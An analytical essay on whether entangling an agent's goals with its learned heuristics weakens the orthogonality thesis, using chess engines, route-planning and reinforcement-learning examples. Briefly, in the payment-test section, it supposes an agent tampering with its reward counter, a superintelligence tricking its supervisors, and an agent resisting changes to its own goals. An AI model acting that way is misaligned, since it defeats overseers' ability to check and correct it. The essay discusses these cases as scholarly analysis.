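# Whether skills tied to a goal weaken the orthogonality thesis or only make unusual goals costlier

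## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and what would it mean for goals and skills to be entangled?

The orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and explained it with a graph. One axis measures intelligence, the other ranges over final goals, and each point represents a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, because a step along one implies no step along the other. In debates about AI, people mostly use the thesis to answer the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to want good things simply by being intelligent.

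The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom lists it beside an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi forever. Most people's first reaction is that nothing so clever could care about something so pointless. Bostrom's answer depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence": skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, and superb planning is all that "intelligence" means here. (One can of course define intelligence so that it includes sensible ends. That settles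 a question about a word and leaves the machine exactly as powerful as it was.)

Bostrom qualified the thesis. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations, and a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An agent may also only count as having a set of motivations if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. In 2012 he called these "weak constraints". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the thesis in almost the same words but drops the word "weak", as *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) pointed out. That essay concludes that the qualifications defeat the thesis outright, which seems too strong, since "more or less" and "in principle" already leave room for exceptions. But the point about integration deserves more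 attention than Bostrom gave it. He treats it as a limit on unintelligent agents, but it might also matter for intelligent ones if a goal is so deeply integrated that nobody can remove it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated a weak form of the claim from a strong one in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it with high intelligence. "Tractable" excludes goals that nobody could work out how to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form adds that such an agent need involve no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, need not be twisted or inefficient, or have a blind spot about itself that keeps it from noticing that paperclips are dull.

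Yudkowsky tests the strong form of the thesis by imagining that aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble figuring out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would not forget to eat while doing so. If the strong form is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as those people, or superintelligent versions of those people, would be. Yudkowsky means this as a claim that could have turned out false, for example if only agents with damaged self-understanding could go on pursuing paperclips.

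A more recent version of the argument appears in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a mind could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes for a large enough payment, another possible mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, without being paid. In principle, then, pursuing something for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means. One person might learn carpentry to get a table, and another because they enjoy it. The argument is good, but it assumes a mind that can already do the cube calculations. It leaves open where that ability came from, and whether a mind that had spent its whole history on some other goal would have it.

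*The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay that rejects the strong form, translates it into something closer to mathematics. Let the complexity of an agent be the length of the code needed to specify it. The strong form then implies roughly this:

complexity of the agent ≈ complexity of its intelligence + complexity of its goal + a constant

If the sum holds, a goal adds only the length of its own description to the agent's, so a goal like making paperclips adds little. The sum fails if some goals can reuse parts of the machinery that makes the agent intelligent, because those goals add less than their full length while the rest add all of it. The essay argues that such reuse is normal and that agents tend not to divide neatly into a part that holds values and a part that holds beliefs.

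Bostrom and Yudkowsky both make claims about which agents are possible, which imply very little about which agents are likely. Bostrom warns in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. Yudkowsky claims only that at least one suitable agent exists somewhere in the whole space of designs, and he names a design that cannot itself take on every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about direct functions of its sensory input, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rework it to care about diamonds in the world. The 2025 supplement likewise says that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people use arguments for mere possibility as if they showed that intelligence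 and motivation have almost no relation in practice. Those arguments don't show this, so an argument that some goals are harder to combine with competence than others could be entirely correct without refuting the weak form.

### A goal that lifts out and a goal that does not

A chess program can show what it would mean for goals and skills to be entangled. Its final goal is checkmate. Capturing the opponent's queen is only a means, so the program should pass up the capture whenever it gets in the way of checkmate.

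No computer can examine every possible continuation of a chess game and choose the best. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, counts about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns in a game, which gives 30^60 sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88. A chess program therefore needs heuristics, which are learned or built-in shortcuts that save computation by exploiting regularities. For example, "keep the king in a corner behind its pawns" lets the program discard, without further analysis, most lines of play in which its king moves to the middle of the board. Heylighen adds that heuristics tend to depend strongly on the type of problem and do not obviously carry over to another.

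Now suppose the pieces move as before, but the winner is the first player to get their own king to the far edge of the board. Everything the program has stored about how pieces move is still true, and its habit of not giving away pieces for nothing is probably still somewhat useful. But the rule about the corner, which was among the better things it knew about chess, now makes it lose games.

How much the change harms the program's play depends on how the program works inside. In a factored agent, the world model, the planner and the goal are separate parts. The world model predicts which position follows from each move, the planner searches through those predictions, and the goal is a test that ranks the positions the planner reaches. To make a king-racing program, a programmer replaces the test for checkmate with a test for reaching the far edge and leaves the other two parts unchanged.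 *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), a blog essay that describes this design, says that people often assume it when they discuss the orthogonality thesis, and that it was the usual assumption about machine intelligence before deep learning.

Many trained systems work differently. Suppose the program is a neural network that takes in a position and puts out a move with no search at all. Engineers trained it by letting it play an enormous number of games and adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that moves that led to wins became more probable. This is amortization, which means doing the computation once, during training, so that it need not be repeated at each decision. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes such systems from planners by how they use the reward. A planner uses it to compare courses of action while choosing, whereas in a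 system like the chess network it only drives updates during training. Engineers could delete the reward signal after training and the network would play exactly as before. The network therefore has no separate component in which they could replace "checkmate" with another goal. Any goal it has is spread through the same weights that produce its skills, such as keeping its king safe.

That is entanglement: the condition in which nobody can separate an agent's goal from its heuristics without loss of competence. As *Orthogonality is expensive* puts the practical upshot, a policy learned for one reward may be really bad under another. ("Policy" is the technical word for whatever maps an agent's situation to its actions.)

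Entanglement can also extend to a system's model of the world. The chess network might at least represent the whole board, and a new policy could use that representation. But when a system learns everything from a single reward, training doesn't reward storing facts that never affected it. The essay's example is early deep Q-learning, in which a network learned to estimate the value of each action directly from reward. Such a system cannot later recover what it ignored in training, so its model of the world fits one goal better than others.

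Goals and skills can also be entangled to a much lesser degree. The essay places full factoring at one end of a curve, with more specialized designs further along it, and puts both human brains and powerful deep learning systems somewhere in between. It argues that designers move along the curve because specialization saves computation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already raised a cruder version of the same worry in the comments under Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier copy of Yudkowsky's entry. He suggested that at some level of organization a system's behaviour may have to reflect its goals, so that no "generic" mid-level behaviour exists for an arbitrary goal to steer. He offered this as one possibility among several and thought it more important that nobody really understood the matter.

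### Design, runtime and three kinds of cost

The revised version of *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that someone could construct an advanced AI to optimize for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. A network that can only play for checkmate lacks orthogonality at runtime. It is still consistent with orthogonality in design, and so with the orthogonality thesis, because its engineers could have trained a different network for the king race.

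Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's formulations are about design, while the essay is about runtime. Its author first put this distinction in a footnote, then moved it into the main text after a reader objected that design was the core of the thesis. In the same exchange, he conceded that he needed a better name than "orthogonality" for what he had in mind, and tried "well factoredness". Much of the disagreement about entanglement comes from people using one word for both properties.

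The word "expensive" needs the same care, because an unusual goal can be expensive in different ways.

Building cost is what it takes to produce an agent that has a given goal from the start. For the king race, that means training a network from scratch on king-race games until it plays them well.

Readiness cost is what it takes to produce an agent that could pursue any of many goals on demand. An example of such an agent is a network that takes a game position and a winning condition as input and plays well whatever the condition is. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies such agents and calls them "goal-conditioned". Their policy takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action.

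Switching cost is the effort needed to give an existing agent a new goal and make it competent again. For the checkmate network, this means retraining it until it stops protecting its king.

These costs can differ widely. The king race might well be no harder to learn from scratch than ordinary chess, in which case the two networks have about the same building cost. Retraining one into the other could still take a lot of work, and preparing a network for every possible winning condition could take far more work than building or retraining either one. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a switching cost when it observes that a policy for one reward may do badly under another, and a readiness cost when it observes that full flexibility means storing information that is useless now but might matter for some other goal. Neither observation settles the building cost of an agent with only one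 strange goal.

People who agree that capable agents' goals and skills are entangled to some degree can still disagree about which goals such agents might have. On one view, capable agents with unusual goals are still possible, but they would need more computation or training, or be less flexible.

On the restriction reading, entanglement limits which goals capable agents can have in practice. Heylighen defends a far-reaching version, in which an intelligence separated from the values it uses to judge what is relevant would face a search too large for any physical computer.

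## Why would an agent with limited computation have skills tied to its goal?

To plan exactly, an agent must follow every possible course of action to its end, and the number of courses multiplies with each step. In chess, a player has about 30 options per turn, by Heylighen's count. Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human, can search over 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware, according to the Stockfish 18 release notes. At that rate, if it skipped nothing, it could search not quite six moves ahead in a second and about nine in a day. Most environments are harder to plan in than chess, because an agent has more options at each step and doesn't know the rules exactly.

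The AI researcher Rohin Shah made the same point about trained AI systems in a comment under John Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He wrote that a model can't pick the best of 10^100 plans when it has only 10^15 arithmetic operations. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable, meaning that a method for solving it exists but no physical computer could finish running it. An agent that has to act anyway must avoid redoing the whole calculation at each decision, usually by storing results.

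### What the agent stores

Suppose an ambulance driver in a new town works out how many minutes each junction is from the hospital and writes the numbers on her map. After that she hardly needs to plan. At each junction, she adds the drive time to each neighbouring junction to the number written there, and takes the road with the smallest total. In reinforcement learning, these numbers are called a value function, which records how good each situation is for reaching the goal. She could store less by drawing only an arrow at each junction, which would be a policy. Or she could remember a rule of thumb such as "don't bother with routes over the bridge", which is a search heuristic.

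If she now has to go to the railway station, the roads are the same, but nearly all the numbers and many of the arrows are wrong. The bridge may be the best route.

The general version of her calculation is the Bellman equation, written here for tasks that come to an end:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of situation s, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all the situations that might come next. The goal is specified only in R, since P just describes the world. But V also appears on the right-hand side, so the value of a situation includes the rewards at every later step. Somebody who has only the finished table of values therefore can't subtract the old goal and add a new one. They need P to recalculate the values, so they can't do it if they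 kept only the action to take in each situation and discarded P.

Stockfish stores results in this way. Its search has to stop somewhere, and it then needs a number for how good the position is. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that this number comes from a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. (NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials reversed.) Each evaluation during a game therefore draws on searches done before it. *Contra Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024) describes a network that goes further. Google DeepMind trained it to match the moves Stockfish chooses after 50 milliseconds of search, and like the checkmate network, it chooses a move without searching.

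An agent's goal can also shape which options it considers. Shah finds it plausible that a trained model generates ten plans, or a million, and picks the best, but he thinks generating them is then most of the work. Changing only how the model picks would therefore do little to make it pursue a different goal. The ambulance driver would still consider ten good routes to the hospital, and would choose the one that passed nearest the station.

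### What flexibility costs

*Orthogonality is expensive* argues from cases like these to a general trade-off. An agent that could switch to any goal would have to store information that its present goal doesn't need, and in the limit all the information there is. It would also have to do without algorithms that exploit the structure of its present task, and it couldn't reuse computation on patterns that recur only in that task.

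With 10,000 junctions on her map, the driver needs 10,000 numbers for one destination and 100 million for every destination. Destinations are also a tiny fraction of the goals she might have. She might want the route with the fewest hills, or the one that passes the most bakeries before noon. She could instead keep only the map and plan each trip from scratch, which saves memory but takes more time. Flexibility requires more memory or more time, which is why designers who care about only a handful of tasks move along the essay's curve towards specialization.

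The essay calls this a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that any two search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem supports less than this claim requires. Its average includes problems with no pattern, whereas an agent faces only the problems of one world. The theorem does imply that an agent must specialize in something to beat blind search. But the agent could specialize in its world rather than its goal, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

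He is more convincing when he says that the important factor is the slope of the curve at the level of ability that near-term AI might reach. If flexibility takes few extra resources at that level, developers might build a few fully general systems, or even a single dominant one. If it takes many, they might build a very large number of small specialists. He has no measurement of the slope, and the argument so far does not provide one.

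Flexibility also comes in degrees. A commenter on the essay suggested that foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, have a limited kind of orthogonality, in that they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, roughly the goals a human might have. If that is right, such a model learned the skills for a wide range of goals during training and would need new learning only for goals outside that range.

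### Stockfish and the pawns

Wentworth's post proposes finding the search process inside a trained AI and pointing it at a new target. The alignment researcher Mark Xu objected, in the thread under the post and in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, that the algorithms that are best at one objective for a given amount of computation mostly can't be retargeted. His example was asking Stockfish, a chess engine, to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has.

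Taken literally, the request sets a goal that Stockfish would have achieved before its first move, because each side starts a game of chess with eight pawns and no rule creates more. Xu's point still holds if White instead scores one point for each white pawn on the board after forty moves, or when the game ends if that comes sooner, and Black tries to keep the score down. The quickest defeat in chess, in which Black gives checkmate on the second move, is then a perfect result for White, who still has all eight pawns, so Black would avoid it. For ordinary Stockfish playing White, the same position is the worst possible result.

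Stockfish's move generator needs no changes for the new goal, since it contains only the rules of chess. The core of the tree search still works too. Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)* describes the search as alpha–beta search with several hand-designed heuristics. Alpha–beta search abandons a line of play as soon as it finds a reply by the opponent that makes the line worse than one already available. This works with any score that one player wants high and the other wants low, including a count of pawns.

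Some of the hand-designed heuristics in the search would still be useful under the new score, and others would not. Chess programs commonly keep a record of which moves have recently refuted others, so that they can try those moves first, and this record would fill up again under the new score. They also commonly skip exchanges that lose material, counting a queen as worth many pawns, which makes sense when the goal is checkmate but not when it is to hoard pawns.

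The position evaluation doesn't carry over to the new goal. According to *Interpretation of the Stockfish evaluation*, the developers now scale its output so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and the evaluation depends much less on material than it used to. A position in which White has given up three pawns for an unstoppable attack would get an excellent score, so a search that relied on these scores would steer towards positions White should now avoid. Older versions calculated the score from chess concepts that experts had coded by hand, so a programmer could have looked for the part about pawns and changed it. In version 16.1, the developers removed the handmade evaluation and relied on neural networks alone.

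Xu's more extreme example is the endgame tables, which record the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left. These are useless for the pawn goal, and he thinks somebody would probably have to recompute all of them. But the same method would work, since programmers compute the tables by working backwards from finished games and could do the same with pawn counts.

Programmers have done something close to this experiment. Fairy-Stockfish is an offshoot of Stockfish that plays chess variants, including ones that users define in a configuration file. One variant, racing kings, is roughly the king race from the checkmate example, with a different starting position and a ban on giving check. In another, antichess, players try to lose all their pieces. The program reuses Stockfish's approach to search, but people trained new networks for the new games. An older version of the project's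 notes lists strong networks for racing kings and five other variants. According to the same notes, Fairy-Stockfish is more than 1,000 Elo points weaker at shogi (Japanese chess) when it uses a handmade evaluation instead of a trained network. A player that far behind can expect to win about one game in 300.

This is decent evidence that the search carries over and that a good evaluation has to be learned again for each game. It doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because most variants also change the rules. The shogi figure compares two evaluations for winning at shogi, one much cruder than the other, so it doesn't show how an evaluation for the wrong goal would perform. Such an evaluation could be worse than a crude one, since it can strongly favor bad positions.

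Fairy-Stockfish also shows how much playing strength a program can lose by being more general. According to its *Playing strength* page, the extra code for other pieces and variants makes it less than half as fast as Stockfish on ordinary chess and lowers its rating by over 100 Elo points, although the difference in speed is smaller when both use neural networks. A player rated 100 points below an opponent would be expected to lose by about 64 to 36 over a hundred games. That loss is noticeable but not severe, though it reflects only the code for handling many sets of rules and doesn't include what the trained networks require.

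### How much a lost heuristic was worth

Xu expects heuristics to be "closer to multiplicative speed ups than additive", which would leave general algorithms unable to compete. If heuristics saved only a fixed amount of work, an agent without them would be just a little slower.

This is plausible because heuristics can greatly reduce the work of search. Suppose a heuristic lets a chess program consider 3 moves per turn instead of 30. The program then does a hundredth of the work to look two moves ahead and one ten-billionth of the work to look ten moves ahead, because the tenfold reduction multiplies with each move. An agent that loses such a heuristic can't make up for it with a somewhat faster computer.

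Xu's own example is sorting. One can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it comes out in order, which for 20 items takes about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average. Quicksort, which repeatedly splits the list into larger and smaller items, needs about a hundred comparisons. But quicksort is a heuristic that works for a whole family of goals. A programmer can give it a different rule for comparing two items, and it will sort by price, by date or in reverse alphabetical order at the same speed. The example therefore shows that exploiting structure saves an enormous amount of computation, but not that the structure is specific to one goal. (Wentworth replied more broadly that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal.) Stockfish is a better example for Xu's purposes, because particular stored results can be seen to become useless.

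The huge factor, however, comes from comparing an agent that has heuristics with one that has none. An agent that keeps pawns could have heuristics of its own. Xu accepts this possibility but points out that it requires assuming equally good heuristics exist. He compares this to the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly the idea that whatever works for agents with one set of values has an equally effective counterpart for agents with another. The assumption won't hold for every goal. If White's score were a scrambled code calculated from the exact position of every piece, there might be no shortcut to find. But that goal would be hard for any agent to achieve, for any reason, and Yudkowsky's strong form already makes an exception for such goals. Keeping pawns, by contrast, is something a network could presumably learn.

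Where good heuristics do exist, Xu thinks that finding them would probably take "an entirely parallel learning process". That would be a lot of extra work for someone converting Stockfish, which has already been trained. But someone building a pawn-keeper from the beginning would only need to train it once, which may take no more resources than training Stockfish did. The example is therefore much stronger evidence about how hard it is to change an agent's goal than about which goals a capable agent can have.

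Xu extends the argument to general intelligence, using humans as an example. He says humans can in theory devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but are much better at seeking status. He and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about whether a similar handicap would make an AI lose out to its rivals.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) also starts from limited computation, but it mostly argues that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without settling what they will be. Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases (a diagonal on the graph of intelligence against goals). Some of her arguments are about heuristics, and others are about values drifting as an agent learns. The difference matters because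 an agent whose values drift may be fully competent at every stage.

Taylor argues that agents with limited computation are far from ideal utility maximizers, whose preferences are consistent enough to be summed up in a single scale of utility and who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Nobody can do this in a complex environment. Taylor infers that unintelligent agents will have rather inconsistent values, while intelligent ones will become more consistent, partly because inconsistency is exploitable. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, will keep paying a small fee for each swap indefinitely. It is therefore awkward to combine low intelligence with consistent values, or high intelligence with inconsistent ones.

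Taylor's argument about drift links intelligence to the form of an agent's goals but not to their content, since an agent can want paperclips as consistently as anything else. The argument also depends on where one looks for the goal. A weak chess program that looks two moves ahead has the same perfectly consistent goal as Stockfish written into its code, but its choices are inconsistent because its estimates are bad. The argument works better for agents that have no such separate goal, whose values one has to infer from their choices. To that extent, it assumes entanglement and so can't establish it.

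A different problem is that an agent has to express its goal in terms of some theory of what exists, and learning can replace that theory. Evolution shaped human values around things like food and social acceptance long before anybody had heard of quantum fields. Researchers have looked for a general way to translate a goal from old concepts into new ones, but Taylor finds the existing proposals unsatisfying. She suggests that paperclips seem most natural as something to care about at around the human level of intelligence, and less natural above it.

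That too is about drift. The agent's goal no longer fits what it has learned, though nobody has swapped the goal or taken away the agent's skills. This might limit which goals an agent can keep after a great deal of learning, which would matter a lot for predicting which goals an AI ends up with. But the limit may be fairly loose. A physicist who believes that a table is mostly empty space can still lay it for dinner. A superintelligence that had no use for the concept of a paperclip could presumably still work out what people meant by the word and store that definition with some extra code.

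Her argument from reuse, which underlies her objection to the complexity sum, comes closer to addressing heuristics. Her example is a mind that works by building certain algebraic structures and looking for analogies between them and the world. A goal stated in terms of those structures takes less code than a goal about something foreign to that mind.

This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it bears directly on how hard an agent is to build. But reuse can shorten the agent's description by no more than the length of the goal's description, which for paperclips is small compared with the rest of a capable mind. Reuse also helps with unusual goals, because an agent that knows a lot about offices already has a concept of paperclips, and its goal only has to refer to it.

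Code length also leaves out computing time, which is most of what heuristics take to produce. Given enough time, a short program could generate all of Stockfish's endgame tables from the rules of chess. The tables therefore add almost nothing to the shortest possible description of Stockfish, however much disk space they fill, but they save it computing time. If we count time as well as length, Taylor's point becomes a claim that an agent needs little extra code or computing time to pursue a goal if the results it has already stored happen to serve that goal too.

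Taylor comes closest to discussing entanglement itself in her remarks on the human brain. She suggests that what looks like a value component in the brain may resemble the function that a deep Q-learning system learns, which absorbs facts about the world along with the values it started from. The ambulance driver's numbers are similar. "Six minutes" written beside a junction reflects both the roads and the driver's goal of reaching the hospital, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone. Taylor offers this as an analogy, without measurements of brains to support it. If the analogy holds, it describes one kind of capable agent but doesn't show that every capable agent must be built that way.

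## Does a higher cost for unusual goals count against the thesis?

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four claims, and a higher cost for unusual goals matters to only some of them. Yudkowsky's weak form says that an agent with any given goal is possible, and his strong form adds that such an agent need involve no special difficulty. Other people take the thesis to mean that any agent design will accept any goal, or that the training methods developers use could give a capable AI more or less any goal.

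### Possible agents

Entanglement doesn't count against the weak form, because a single possible agent is enough to make it true, even if that agent's goal and skills are completely entangled. Such an agent could be a machine that learned all its habits and shortcuts by making paperclips, so that nobody could get it to do anything else competently. It would still turn whatever it could reach into paperclips. Heylighen calls stories about paperclip maximizers "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between values and intelligence, in which he includes heuristics, but this example works without that assumption. He also observes that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a good reason not to expect such a mind to evolve, but engineers can choose what to reward when they train a machine.

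The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, lists what a person must believe to deny the weak form. He first excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals too complicated for any agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Anyone who says that no efficient agent could have one of the remaining goals must also say that a human society would fail to design an efficient agent with that goal, even with a million years, huge resources and every motive to succeed.

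A society with a million years to spend could build a highly intelligent system with an unusual goal even if that took a great deal of work, so the extra work doesn't show that such a system is impossible. Because Armstrong's argument allows for that much time, it doesn't show that the work would be small. Critics of the thesis mostly accept that such systems are possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a blog essay that attacks much of what people infer from the thesis, fully concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer exists somewhere in the space of possible minds.

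### The payment test

Yudkowsky's test for the strong form compares an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake with people who make them because aliens pay. Most of the difficulty that entanglement creates is the same on both sides of this comparison. Hardly anybody has heuristics for making paperclips. If the aliens made their offer tomorrow, people would have to learn how wire behaves, which machines jam, and eventually how to run most of the world's steel industry for a single product. An agent that wanted paperclips and started with the same general knowledge would have to learn the same things, so any delay or expense would apply to both.

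(Taylor more or less accepts the test, but thinks the payment should come in the far future, perhaps in another universe, so that it works more like a final goal. Her version has the further advantage that the paid workers can't spend their first million on a wire factory.)

One might object that nobody can give an entangled mind a new motive and leave the rest as it was. Perhaps a person's skill at negotiating depends on wanting other people's approval, and somebody who wanted only paperclips would be bad at it. Armstrong describes a way round this. A person with a gun to their head will pursue the gunman's aims in minute detail without becoming any less intelligent. So he imagines a machine that combines a human-level mind, which wants to survive or to collect an internal reward, with a simple automatic system that measures progress towards some goal and rewards or punishes the mind accordingly.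 The machine as a whole pursues the goal, and the inner mind keeps the skills that depend on its own wants because nobody has taken those wants away.

The construction works only for goals that the simple part can measure, and it gives the inner mind a reason to cheat, because tampering with a paperclip counter is much easier than making a trillion paperclips. Another of Armstrong's proposals has a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence, and he admits that it would similarly fail if the superintelligence could trick any possible committee. His two-part machine is therefore fairly convincing for agents about as capable as people, but less so for agents far more capable than whatever is checking their work.

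The strong form makes an exception for the difficulty of working out how to achieve the goal, so a defender also needs to say whether that difficulty includes learning heuristics. Yudkowsky says the exception covers only the search for external actions that achieve external goals. Learning good heuristics for making paperclips seems to fall under it, because an agent with limited computation has no other way to find good actions in time.

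That answer could make the strong form too easy to defend. Whenever an agent with a strange goal needed more resources, a defender could say the goal must have been harder than it looked. Yudkowsky says he doesn't want the thesis to be true by definition, and he names difficulties that would count against it. For example, an agent with a particular goal might have special trouble making sure it keeps pursuing that goal, or designing a successor that would.

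The payment test sorts the burdens of an unusual goal by whether a paid agent would face them too. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists what a superintelligence would have to do to keep a goal like maximizing paperclips, and presents the whole list as a "compute penalty". By this test, most of the items are not penalties. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants the aliens' money must both learn enough physics, economics and strategy to get their way, and both must fend off rivals. Both must also keep the concept of a paperclip coherent as their picture of the world changes, since the paid agent needs to know what the aliens will count.

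Two items differ between the agents. The agent whose final goal is paperclips must keep caring about them after discovering that this goal was an accident of training, and it must resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. A paid agent can give up paperclips as soon as the payments stop. It must still keep whatever final goals make it want the payment, so the difference may be small. If the strong form is false, these two requirements seem more likely to be the reason than the loss of heuristics, which affects both agents equally.

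Taylor states the strong form differently, as a sum with one term for an agent's intelligence and one for its goal, but none for goal-specific skills. This omission hardly matters when the sum measures code length, but the sum would fail badly if it measured computing time. "Find the prime factors of this 600-digit number" is a short goal that is extremely hard to achieve. Yudkowsky can attribute that to the goal's own difficulty, but Taylor's sum includes only the goal's description. So two people can agree on how much Stockfish would have to relearn to hoard pawns and still disagree about whether that relearning refutes strong orthogonality, because they have different sums in mind.

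Yudkowsky also points out that theorists can already write formulas for agents with unlimited computing power, and that these formulas work with any goal. Someone who thinks that, say, every AI must end up valuing all sapient life has to claim that engineers can adapt such a formula to limited computing power for that goal but not for making paperclips. Yudkowsky knows of no reason to expect this.

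Entanglement may be the missing reason, because much of the shrinking comes from heuristics, and which heuristics are useful depends on the goal. But the argument would also require that good heuristics exist for protecting sapient life and not for making paperclips. It is hard to believe that none exist for paperclips, since people who make them for money have found good methods.

### Designs that won't take every goal

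Yudkowsky rejects the idea that every agent design should accept every goal, and gives AIXI-tl as an example. It is based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about what it will perceive next and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI-tl does something similar within limits on computing time and program length. Its goals can concern only its sensory input, so a designer who wants huge diamonds can at best reward it for seeing them, and a convincing picture would earn the same reward.

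Theorists can loosen such limits. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows AIXI-like agents a much larger set of goals by using a general class of utility functions, which can assign value to whole histories of actions and observations and don't have to add up a reward signal. But Yudkowsky's example still applies, because a history of observations isn't a diamond.

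Taylor has since gone much further, suggesting in a forum comment that orthogonality holds for almost no architectures. It may still hold for some, and she thinks the best version of the thesis claims only that such architectures exist. Her example is Minecraft, a video game in which players explore, gather materials and can eventually win by killing a dragon. A developer could reward an agent only for winning, but Taylor says this fails in practice. (An untrained agent almost never wins by accident, so it has almost no successes to learn from.) The usual remedy is reward shaping, or adding rewards for useful steps along the way, such as exploring or finding new resources. The resulting agent is more likely to win, even though its reward no longer matches the developer's goal. Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning is a non-orthogonal architecture, because some reward functions lead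 to more competence than others.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured the same kind of effect in a simulated world. A bird hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors on a grid of nine squares. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer cares only about how many worms the bird eats, but can also reward it for taking actions it hasn't taken recently.

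In one experiment, the bird could see only its own location, whether it was hungry and whether there was a worm on its square, and it planned as if there were nothing else to know.

| Bird | Steps per worm eaten |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | about 116,000 |
| Moves at random | about 167 |
| Rewarded for eating and novelty | about 13 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | about 9 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms, which was exactly the designer's goal, did far worse than a bird with no goal at all. The best reward the researchers found weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, and the bird with that reward ate more than 8,000 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating. It still did somewhat worse than a bird that could remember where it had already looked, so the reward for novelty was making up for a poor memory.

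In another experiment, the bird could see everything but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate depths but made no difference once the bird could look eight steps ahead, which was always far enough to reach a worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, agents without such limits gain nothing from a substitute goal. If so, the disadvantage of having an inconvenient goal comes from a particular limit on the agent, and it can disappear when that limit does.

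Yudkowsky's reply to arguments like Taylor's is that an agent can value exploration as a means. A critic who says that a paperclip maximizer will fall behind because it has no curiosity about electromagnetism must know a better policy for making paperclips, and a sufficiently capable agent would know that policy too. This reply works well for an agent that is already capable, but it doesn't help a Minecraft agent at the start of training, which doesn't know that there is a dragon, let alone that looking for iron might be a step towards killing it.

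Still, designers can build a version of Yudkowsky's reply into an agent that is learning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent with two parts. One part keeps the designer's goal and learns what reward to give the other, which plans and acts to maximize that reward. The two parts share a fixed amount of computing time per decision, so searching for a good reward leaves less time for planning. Even so, the divided agents did better in several small worlds and at the board game Othello than agents that used all their computing time to plan directly for the designer's goal. The researchers designed the small worlds to show the effect, so it may be weaker elsewhere. But the divided agent as a whole has the goal that the simpler design handled badly, and it values exploration only because exploring helps it achieve that goal.

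Taylor also applies her argument to humans. People don't seem to want to pass on as many of their genes as possible, though one might expect that wanting this directly would make them fittest. She infers that evolution was probably searching through designs that aren't orthogonal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues had already formalized this idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, where the best rewards for an animal are whichever ones lead to evolutionary success across its environments.

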